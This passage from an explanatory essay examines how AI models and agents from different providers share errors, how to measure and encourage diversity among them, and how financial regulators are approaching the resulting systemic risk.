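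The overlap appears to be larger in forecasting. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, making the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But some correlation is unavoidable, because Spiro measured all three forecasts of each event against the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing a misconception.

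### What different models still share

Models from different providers can share more than training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also lists an ancestor model, software tools, prompts and a specification. In some respects, a fixed program that checks one fact may differ more from a language model than another language model does.

Agents on different models can also receive the same misleading input. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes a simulation in which three reviewers vote on whether an action is safe. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they approved unsafe actions 97.3% of the time if they had the same model label and 96.8% if they had different ones. When they got their evidence by separate routes, the rate fell to 6.7%. The simulated reviewers were simple programs, so these figures mostly reflect the researchers' assumptions and are weak evidence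 of how much real models differ. They are consistent with Kohli's simulated market, where ten equal providers gave no protection against a false signal that reached all of them.

In the data center, all thousand agents receive the same timeout message. An agent that also tries to reach its servers through a second network can find out that the stall is temporary, whichever model it runs on.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

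Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that the correlation between each pair of models is not enough, in general, to estimate how often many models all fail together. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of question and two groups of three models.

| Kind of question | Models that fail in the first group | Models that fail in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
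| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both groups, each of the three models fails on half the questions and each pair fails together on a quarter, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first group and on none in the second.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of AI models predicted that they would all fail on 2.3%. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 8%. Mistakes in the answer key could also add to the count, because correct answers would be marked wrong.

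Predictions from pairwise correlations got worse as Chen added models. This would happen if all the models fail on a few of the same problems. Suppose all models fail on 5% of problems and each independently fails on 20% of the rest. Two models then both fail on 8.8% of problems, and five all fail on just over 5%, but adding more models cannot bring this below 5%. Any system that chooses among the models' answers, whether by a vote or by sending each question to the most suitable model, will also fail on at least 5% of problems.

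Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all the models share. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, every question was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. When Chen removed the options from some of these questions and asked for written answers, all the models failed on 10 of 79. With only a few options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to guess correctly. An agent deciding how to handle a timeout may have no list of options, so a multiple-choice test could make a set of models look safer than it is.

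### Several models from one dataset

Even companies that train their own models may have to use the same data. Suppose five banks train models on the same loan records, and an applicant needs only one bank to judge the application correctly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person.

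A trained model depends on which records are in the dataset and on random choices during training, such as the starting values. A number called the seed determines those choices. (Temperature instead varies the answers of a model that has already been trained.) Training again with a new seed may fix an error that came from an unlucky seed, but it won't fix one that arose because the dataset lacks the necessary cases.

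Cohen and colleagues make this precise with a grid for a single applicant. Each row is a seed, each column is a possible dataset, and each cell shows whether the resulting model judges the applicant correctly. Let q be the probability that a random cell is wrong. The replicability parameter, ρ, is the highest probability that two models trained with the same seed on different random datasets give an applicant different answers. In this section, ρ does not mean the pairwise correlation. If ρ is small, the answers in most rows are nearly all the same.

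1. Call the answer that a seed gives on most datasets its usual answer. A seed whose usual answer is wrong fails on at least half of the datasets. If more than 2q of the seeds were like this, more than q of the cells would be wrong. At most 2q of the seeds therefore have a wrong usual answer.
2. On average, at most a share ρ of the seeds depart from their usual answers on a given dataset. Datasets on which more than √ρ of the seeds do so can therefore make up at most √ρ of all datasets, since otherwise the average would exceed ρ.
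3. On any other dataset, a new seed fails only if its usual answer is wrong or it departs from its usual answer. The probability of this is at most 2q + √ρ, so the probability that k independently chosen seeds all fail is at most (2q + √ρ)^k.

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and k = 5, the bound is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. It holds for at least 90% of datasets.

All five models could fail on the remaining datasets, which may be up to 10% of the total. Including these raises the bound on the chance of joint failure to 10.2%, which is no better than the 10% for a single model. A different cutoff in step 2 gives a more useful bound. If the proof uses 0.25 instead of √ρ = 0.1, at most 4% of datasets are bad, and the bound on the others is 0.45⁵, or 1.8%. The total is then just under 6%.

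Cohen and colleagues also prove that bad datasets can be a real obstacle. Suppose one network incident in 1,000 is a brief stall that looks like a hardware failure, and all the companies train their agents on the same 1,000 incidents. The dataset has a 37% chance of containing no such stall, in which case all the agents may mistake a stall for a hardware failure, whatever their seeds. Reducing the chance of a missing example to 1% takes about 4,600 incidents, and each further tenfold reduction takes another 2,300. For some learning problems, the amount of data must grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ) to reduce the probability of joint failure on a particular case to γ.

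The alternative is to train each model on separate data. If five models learn from five independent datasets of the original size, they all fail with probability q⁵, or 0.001% when q = 0.1. This takes five times as much data, but making a learning method highly replicable also takes a lot of data. The amount needed grows roughly with 1/ρ², which is 10,000 when ρ = 0.01. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate datasets unless someone needs replicability for another reason.

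If no more data is available, the operators can split what they have, but each model then has less to learn from. Suppose a model trained on all the data misjudges a certain kind of case 10% of the time, and a model trained on half of it does so 14% of the time. Two operators who share the first model fail together 10% of the time. If they instead use models trained on separate halves, they fail together only 2% of the time, but each operator makes 40% more errors.

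Krogh and Vedelsby had tried a milder version of this trade. They trained five small neural networks on 200 examples and withheld a different 40 from each, expecting the networks to become less accurate but to disagree more. In the experiment they report, the ensemble's error was about the same as when every network used all 200. In other experiments, withholding examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

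The theory covers yes-or-no decisions by models that learn from examples. Most operators of language-model agents don't train a model from scratch, but they may adapt the same existing one. Suppose one base model in ten always misreads a certain kind of timeout, however a company adapts it, and the others never do. If five companies adapt the same base model, the chance that all five misread the timeout is 10%. It falls to 0.001% if each company starts from a different, independently trained model. Using new random seeds to adapt the shared model would not lower the 10%.

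### Randomized copies of the same program

Software can also make copies of one program differ automatically. The best-known method, address space layout randomization, places a program's code and data at random positions in memory. This hinders the many attacks that exploit a bug by making the program jump to a particular address. If a thousand companies run identical copies, an attack that works on one works on all of them. Geer and colleagues made this argument about operating systems in 2003, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*.

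Suppose each copy sits at one of 65,536 equally likely positions and the attacker has to guess which. If the attacker tries once at each of the thousand companies, the chance of getting into at least one is about 1.5%. But the bug is still there, and a wrong guess often crashes the program, so the attempts could still take many of the companies offline. An attacker who can keep trying, or who finds a second bug that reveals the position, may eventually get in.

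This kind of diversity doesn't lower accuracy, because the copies still give the same answers to ordinary inputs. For the same reason, it doesn't prevent shared errors in judgment, so a thousand agents with randomized memory would still all misread the timeout.

### The loss from a weaker model

A company that switches to a weaker model for variety bears the loss itself. If the new model misreads 8% of stalls instead of 5%, the company makes 80 needless moves per 1,000 stalls instead of 50.

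Running several models can also reduce accuracy. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and compared the accuracy of each group's majority vote with that of its best member. On difficult questions, the vote was 10 percentage points less accurate on average, because two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. On an easier mix of questions, the loss was 2 points.

Mixing models worked better when the models were about equally accurate. Chen compared votes among three different models with votes among three answers from the best model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the single model, and the different models' votes were 2.7 points more accurate on average. On a set of mathematics problems where the models' errors were more correlated, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

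In theory, an operator could avoid the loss by sending each question to a model that will get it right. On the easier mix, choosing perfectly would have raised accuracy to 96.7%, compared with 92.3% for the best single model. Chen tried four ways of predicting which model to use, and none gained much. One used GPT-5-mini to choose, and it sent every question to the best model.

Accuracy and diversity can also be compatible. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, employers collectively hired the best applicants when each used a recent model from one of five companies. These models made more correlated errors than randomly chosen models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. An operator that wants variety therefore loses the least accuracy by choosing among models that perform about equally well on its own task.

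### Measuring diversity on the same inputs

The most direct way to test whether two models differ usefully is to give them the same cases, with known answers, and count how often both fail. Suppose a company tests two models on 1,000 past incidents. Model A is wrong on 50, model B on 80, and both are wrong on 20.

| Measure | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 2% | How often a person who needs one correct answer gets none |
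| B wrong when A is wrong | 40% | How often B fails as a backup for A |
| Joint failures compared with independence | 5 times as many | Whether the failures coincide more than chance would predict |
| Pairwise correlation of errors | 0.27 | How much the errors vary together |

If the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.4% of incidents, or 4 cases instead of 20. B fails on 40% of the cases where the company would need it as a backup, even though the correlation is only 0.27. With more than two models, the company should count the cases on which they all fail, since that number can't be calculated from pairwise figures.

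An operator that has models vote also needs to know how often they give the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026) measure this, correcting for chance, in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. Among the cases where at least one of two models was wrong, they find the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They then compare this with the share expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models give each of the question's wrong answers. This makes it less likely that a common wrong answer will be mistaken for a special similarity between the two models.

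Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict shared failures without an answer key. They collected the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a file-compression program. If two texts contain similar patterns, compressing them together saves space. Suppose one text compresses to 100 bytes, another to 120, and the two together to 150. The pair takes 50 bytes more than the smaller text alone, and dividing that by the larger size, 120, gives a distance of 0.42. If the texts shared nothing, the pair would take 220 bytes and the distance would be 1. Tieman and Markou adjusted these distances to remove similarities that come only from using the same characters equally often.

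Models whose writing patterns differed more tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. After adjusting for the models' accuracy and for similarities in meaning, the rank correlation averaged −0.22 and was negative on every test. Agreement beyond chance, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among those with the least similar. Differences in meaning alone predicted almost nothing. Comparing writing patterns could help an operator decide which models to test first, but the relationship is too weak to replace a test on known cases.

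Disagreement between models is easy to measure without an answer key. Krogh and Vedelsby's formula shows that models that disagree widely must have a large average error, since the ensemble's error can't be negative, but models that agree may all be right or all be wrong.

Direct tests become impractical when failures are very rare. Suppose two models each fail once in 100,000 cases. If their failures are independent, both models fail on the same case once in 10 billion cases, and a company would need to test tens of billions of cases to confirm it. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish the independence of separately written programs at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

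## Who pays for diversity and who could require it

Suppose one company in the data center switches to its second-best model to add variety. The switch costs it $1,000 a year in extra errors, but also makes the backup site less likely to overflow, which saves the thousand companies $5,000 a year in total. Only $5 of that goes to the company that switched. It loses $995 a year while the group gains $4,000, so each company does best by keeping its first-choice model while the others switch.

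A larger operator would keep more of the benefit. A firm that ran 400 of the thousand agents would get back $2,000 for each agent it switched, which is more than the switch costs. With these figures, an operator must run a fifth of all the agents to recover the cost of switching.

The incentive to randomize is even weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. An employer that adds a lottery for close cases may hire slightly worse people, while all the benefit goes to applicants whom every employer would otherwise have rejected.

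### The regulator's dilemma

*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) models a similar conflict among banks. Several banks divide their money among several assets, and each asset makes a random loss. A bank fails if its total loss exceeds its reserves. If k banks fail at once, the cost to society is kˢ, where s is at least 1. Ten simultaneous failures therefore cost as much as ten separate ones if s = 1, and as much as a hundred separate ones if s = 2.

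A bank usually lowers its own risk by spreading its money over many assets. But if banks all spread their money the same way, they hold the same portfolio and fail at the same time.

Suppose two banks can invest in two kinds of loan whose losses are independent. In any year, each kind has a 90% chance of keeping its value, an 8% chance of losing 30% and a 2% chance of losing 60%. A bank fails if it loses at least 20% of its money.

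| How the two banks invest | Chance that each bank fails | Exactly one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each in a different kind of loan | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| One in a single kind, the other half and half | 10% and 4.6% | 9% | 2.8% |
| Both half and half | 4.6% | 0% | 4.6% |

A bank that splits its money evenly between two kinds of loan survives a 30% loss on one kind, because that is only 15% of its total. It fails if either kind loses 60% or if both lose 30%. No other split is safer, so each of the two banks prefers this one whatever the other does. When both choose it, the chance that they fail together rises from 1% to 4.6%.

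If a double failure costs society c times as much as a single failure, the expected cost is 0.18 + 0.01c when the banks hold different loans and 0.046c when both split their money. The banks' choice is therefore worse for society only if c is more than 5, which in the model means that s is above about 2.3. A regulator who only wants fewer failures has no reason to intervene.

Larger reserves would also help. If both banks split their money evenly and could survive losses up to 30%, they would fail together only 0.36% of the time. But reserves are expensive, and Beale and colleagues suggest that rewarding banks for diversifying in different ways could reduce the need for them. In their model, the amount of risk banks take and the degree to which their holdings differ largely explain the expected cost of multiple failures. A regulator could estimate both from individual banks' exposures.

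When companies all combine the same AI models, each company can make fewer errors, but the companies become more likely to make the same ones. Suppose three models each wrongly reject 5% of suitable applicants, independently of one another. If three employers each use a different model, all three reject the same suitable applicant 0.0125% of the time. If every employer instead runs all three models and follows the majority, each employer's error rate falls to 0.7%. But the employers now make identical decisions, so all three reject the same suitable applicant 0.7% of the time, nearly sixty times as often. Real models' errors overlap, which would make the difference smaller.

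Majority votes would be better for the backup site, though. If a third of the thousand companies ran each model, an error by any one model would send more than 300 companies to a site with room for 100. With the same 5% error rates, this would happen on 14% of stalls. With majority votes, all thousand companies would arrive together, but only on 0.7% of stalls.

### When randomizing pays the operator

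An agent that leaves a crowded road or server gains immediately, so its operator needs no rule to make it move. This incentive ends once the options are equally attractive, and capacity can still be poorly used at that point, as in the earlier game with three agents and one place.

Randomness also helps when somebody is trying to predict the agent. Suppose a shop's agent can check one refund claim in ten. If it always checks the largest claims, a fraudster can avoid being checked by asking for less. If it picks claims at random, every false claim has a 10% chance of being caught, and fraud loses money on average once the penalty is more than nine times the refund.

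A company that uses a second model to check the first also benefits directly, provided the two fail on different cases. But it doesn't benefit from delaying its agent when places are first come, first served, or from a random draw that selects a worse candidate.

The employer neither gains nor loses by breaking exact ties at random, so a default setting may be enough in those cases. The British rule on random delays for car chargers also relies on a default.

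### What each party can see and change

| Party | What it can observe | What it can control | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Use of its models by all its customers, within its privacy terms | Which version each customer gets, and when | Agents on other providers' models |
| Operator | Its own agents' decisions and errors | Its own models, delays and thresholds | Other operators' agents |
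| Regulator | Whatever it can make companies report or test | Defaults, limits and tests for companies under its authority | Agents outside its authority, and shared parts that nobody reports |

A provider could create variety more easily than anyone else, by training several versions of a model and assigning customers to them at random. If one version misreads 5% of stalls and another 8%, and half the customers use each, the average error rate is 6.5%. Moving customers between versions every month would spread the extra errors evenly, which no operator could arrange alone. But a competitor could offer everyone a model with a 5% error rate, giving customers a reason to leave.

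How much the versions differ matters more than how many there are. Giving each customer a different sampling seed would achieve very little, and versions adapted from one base model may all keep its errors.

Providers can also release updates in stages. If a new version reaches another 10% of customers each week and the provider finds a fault on the eighth day, only 20% of customers have the faulty version. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers within hours. Security fixes are harder to stagger. Breeden (2026) points out in *Agents of change*, a speech on AI and financial stability, that attackers can study a released fix to find the weakness it repairs, then exploit that weakness against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

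An operator can use several providers without asking anyone's permission. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, covers one version of this in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The FSB advises firms that use outside AI for important tasks to plan for losing it, for instance by arranging an alternative provider or a way to do the work by hand.

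Such a plan protects against an outage but does little about shared errors. If the alternative provider is only on standby, every firm still uses its main model on ordinary days and makes that model's mistakes. If hundreds of firms have named the same alternative, an outage at the main provider will send them all there at once, and the alternative may fail under the load.

Only a regulator can readily compare the agents of competing companies. It could send each company the same 1,000 cases and count the cases that every agent fails. It could also combine the inventories of AI systems that the FSB wants firms to keep, which would show how many firms depend on the same model.

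A cap on any one model's market share would be easier to check than the results of such tests, but it might achieve much less than it seems to. Suppose agents on the same model always match, and agents on different models have a pairwise correlation of r. For a large crowd, the effective number of agents is

1 / [r + (1 − r)H]

where H is the sum of the models' squared market shares, a measure that competition authorities also use. If one model has 80% of the market and two others have 10% each, H is 0.66. A 20% cap that produced five equal shares would lower it to 0.2. If the models are uncorrelated, the cap raises the effective number from 1.5 to 5. If r is 0.5, it rises only from 1.2 to 1.7.

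A regulator could instead charge a fee for using the most common model. Companies that lose little by switching would then switch first, and the regulator wouldn't have to choose which companies must switch. To set the fee, it would still have to estimate the harm from joint failure, and nobody has good figures for that.

### Compliance in name only

An operator told to use two models could buy two products with different names that run on the same model, perhaps without knowing it. The FSB report notes that outside suppliers may change the model inside a product without adequate notice, so two products that use different models now could later share one. Some international banks already write notification clauses into their contracts and watch suppliers' release notes for new AI features.

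The operator could also comply without adding much diversity by sending 99% of its decisions to one model and 1% to the other. It could give two models the same data feed, so that both receive the same false report. A company required to add a random delay could compute it from the incident number, which is the same for every company.

Testing for correlated errors is better than counting brands, but operators can game a badly chosen measure too. Suppose models A and B fail on the same 5% of cases, so their errors have a correlation of 1. The operator then makes B fail at random on a fifth of the other cases. The correlation drops to 0.41, although B still fails every time A does and is now a far worse model. A rule should therefore limit joint failures and set a minimum accuracy for each model. The regulator would also have to keep its test cases secret and replace them regularly, or operators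 could prepare their agents for those cases alone.

### What financial authorities have proposed

Authorities have discussed this problem most in finance, but their proposals so far mainly concern monitoring and the risks of individual firms. In 2024 the FSB named market correlations and dependence on a few providers among four main AI vulnerabilities. In October 2025 it published a report on how authorities can monitor AI adoption and dependence on a few providers, which Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) summarizes.

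In its June 2026 consultation report, the FSB warns that reliance on common models, data or infrastructure can make institutions behave alike, which can worsen herding and shortages of cash in a crisis. But it recommends that each firm respond to concentration by recording and managing its own dependence on outside suppliers. It also suggests joint exercises in which firms and AI providers rehearse a disruption that affects the whole sector.

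Nothing in the consultation report would make firms choose different models. Its 12 practices are voluntary, and the FSB states that it doesn't intend them to influence which AI technology a firm adopts. The final version came out on October 15, 2026, with revised material on AI agents and outside suppliers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version is still a flexible, non-binding framework. During the consultation, the Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, opposed turning the practices into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026).

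The FSB also advises firms to apply the practices in proportion to their size, complexity and connections to others. This is sensible for risks that a firm creates by itself but works badly for correlated failure, because a thousand small companies using the same model could each qualify for the lightest treatment and still overwhelm the backup site together.

Existing trading rules have a similar gap. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* explains that regulators require investment firms to respect order limits, test their algorithms and be able to pause their own trading in an emergency. The article criticizes regulators for often assuming that one firm's behavior leads directly to instability in the whole market. An algorithm that passes every test on its own can still cause a crash when a hundred firms run similar ones.

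The Bank of England has paid more attention to how agents behave as a group. A parliamentary committee accused it of taking a "wait and see" approach, but Breeden (2026) rejected the charge in an April 1 letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs.

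In the June speech, Breeden said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. One possible remedy is to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. Breeden did not propose requiring firms to use different models or to randomize.

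Breeden came closest to a diversity requirement when discussing cyberattacks. Regulators, Breeden said, should expect disruption to hit several firms at once more often. Breeden also raised the questions of whether key firms need completely separate backup systems and whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic services, as in a Ukrainian banking program from 2022. Requiring separate systems would be a way to require diversity, but for recovery after an attack, not for everyday decisions.

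More regulation may follow. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that the speech signaled a need for AI-specific rules, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Other official warnings have had different priorities. In *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, Randall (2026) reported that the FSB, the US brokerage regulator FINRA and Canada's banking regulator OSFI had each described AI as a threat to financial stability, citing high share prices, borrowing by small investors and cyberattacks.

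### Stopping every agent at once

Breeden also asked whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. These would interrupt the selling and give people time to find the fault, but they would not make the agents any less alike. If the agents resume trading unchanged and receive the same prices, they may all start selling again.

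The restart after a halt reaches every agent at the same moment, just as car chargers all start again when power comes back after a cut. Adding jitter, so that agents return at random times over several minutes, would reduce the rush.

Traders may also rush to sell before a halt they expect. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day if a leading share index fell by 7%. This happened on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the rule. The market might have fallen anyway, but a fixed, widely known threshold gives similar agents one more reason to act together.

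Stopping every agent is also wasteful if only some are at fault. If 400 of a thousand agents run a faulty model, a general halt stops the 600 that work too. To stop only the 400, the authority has to know which model each agent runs. Germany already makes trading firms label orders that come from algorithms. Adding the name of the underlying model to such a label would make a narrower halt possible and show how much of a wave of selling came from one model.

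### Auditing random decisions

Required randomness conflicts with ordinary ways of testing software. In one FSB report example, a firm asks a language model the same question several times, hours or days apart, to confirm that the answers stay similar. An agent that deliberately gives different answers would look defective in this test. In another example, a firm keeps an agent away from financial transactions until it has done more tests, partly because the underlying language model makes the agent's steps less predictable.

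The conflict largely disappears if ordinary code draws the random number and the model only sets the probability. A tester can then check that the model sets the same probability for the same case. If a log records the probability, the random number and the result, an auditor can confirm that the result followed from the other two.

A log alone doesn't stop an operator from drawing again until it likes the result. An employer that wanted to reject a particular applicant from an even lottery would need only two draws on average. The employer can rule this out by committing itself in advance:

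1. Before applications open, its software generates a secret random seed and publishes a fingerprint of it. The fingerprint is a short code that anyone can calculate from the seed, but nobody can feasibly work backward from it or find another seed that matches.
2. After the deadline, the employer fixes the order of the applicants. The software combines the seed with each applicant's place on the list to produce that person's lottery number.
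3. When the decisions are final, the employer gives the seed to an auditor, who checks it against the fingerprint and recalculates every number.

Each employer needs its own seed, or an applicant in the same place on two lists would get the same number on both. The seed has to stay secret until the end, since anyone who learned it early could predict the draw. The employer must not choose the order of the list, because it could move a favored applicant to a lucky place. Sorting applications by arrival time would be one way to prevent that.

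Publishing the probabilities allows a simpler check. If a company says its agent moves in 10% of incidents, the agent should move about 100 times in 1,000 incidents, and usually between 81 and 119. A count of 150 would show that the stated probability was wrong, but a count of 110 would show very little. This check can't detect whether several companies' agents move together.

### Liability and the cost of more variants

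It is less clear who should pay when a random choice does harm. For example, a required delay of 40 seconds might lengthen a company's outage and cause a loss that a shorter draw would have avoided. According to the FSB report, financial institutions that use outside AI suppliers remain accountable for the results. By the same reasoning, an operator shouldn't escape responsibility by blaming the random number. A court could judge whether the range of delays was reasonable given what the company knew, regardless of how the draw came out. A law that requires the delay could protect companies that comply.

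Variants assigned by a provider are harder to defend. If the provider knowingly gives a customer the version that misreads 8% of stalls, the customer can object that others got the 5% version for the same price. The provider would at least have to disclose the practice, and it could offer a discount or regularly rotate customers between versions. Disclosure would also address a concern raised in the FSB report, that firms can't manage models that change without their knowledge.

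People affected by a decision also need an explanation. An employer can tell a rejected applicant that their score fell in the range where applicants were chosen at random, what the odds were, and which number was drawn. The applicant can then dispute the score or the limits of that range, but not the result of the draw.

A provider with five versions also has to test each one, and may need to run five sets of tests before releasing a security fix. Breeden warns that fixes must reach the financial sector and its suppliers quickly, so a delay in testing could do more harm than the variety prevents. If each version has an independent 2% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one of the five has one is 9.6%, though each flaw would expose only a fifth of the customers.

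Random delays and varied thresholds avoid most of this cost, because every operator can keep the same well-tested model. A regulator worried about crowding could start with these, since varied thresholds also worked well in Kohli's simulated market. If the danger is instead a shared error, somebody has to pay to build, test and maintain models that fail on different cases.
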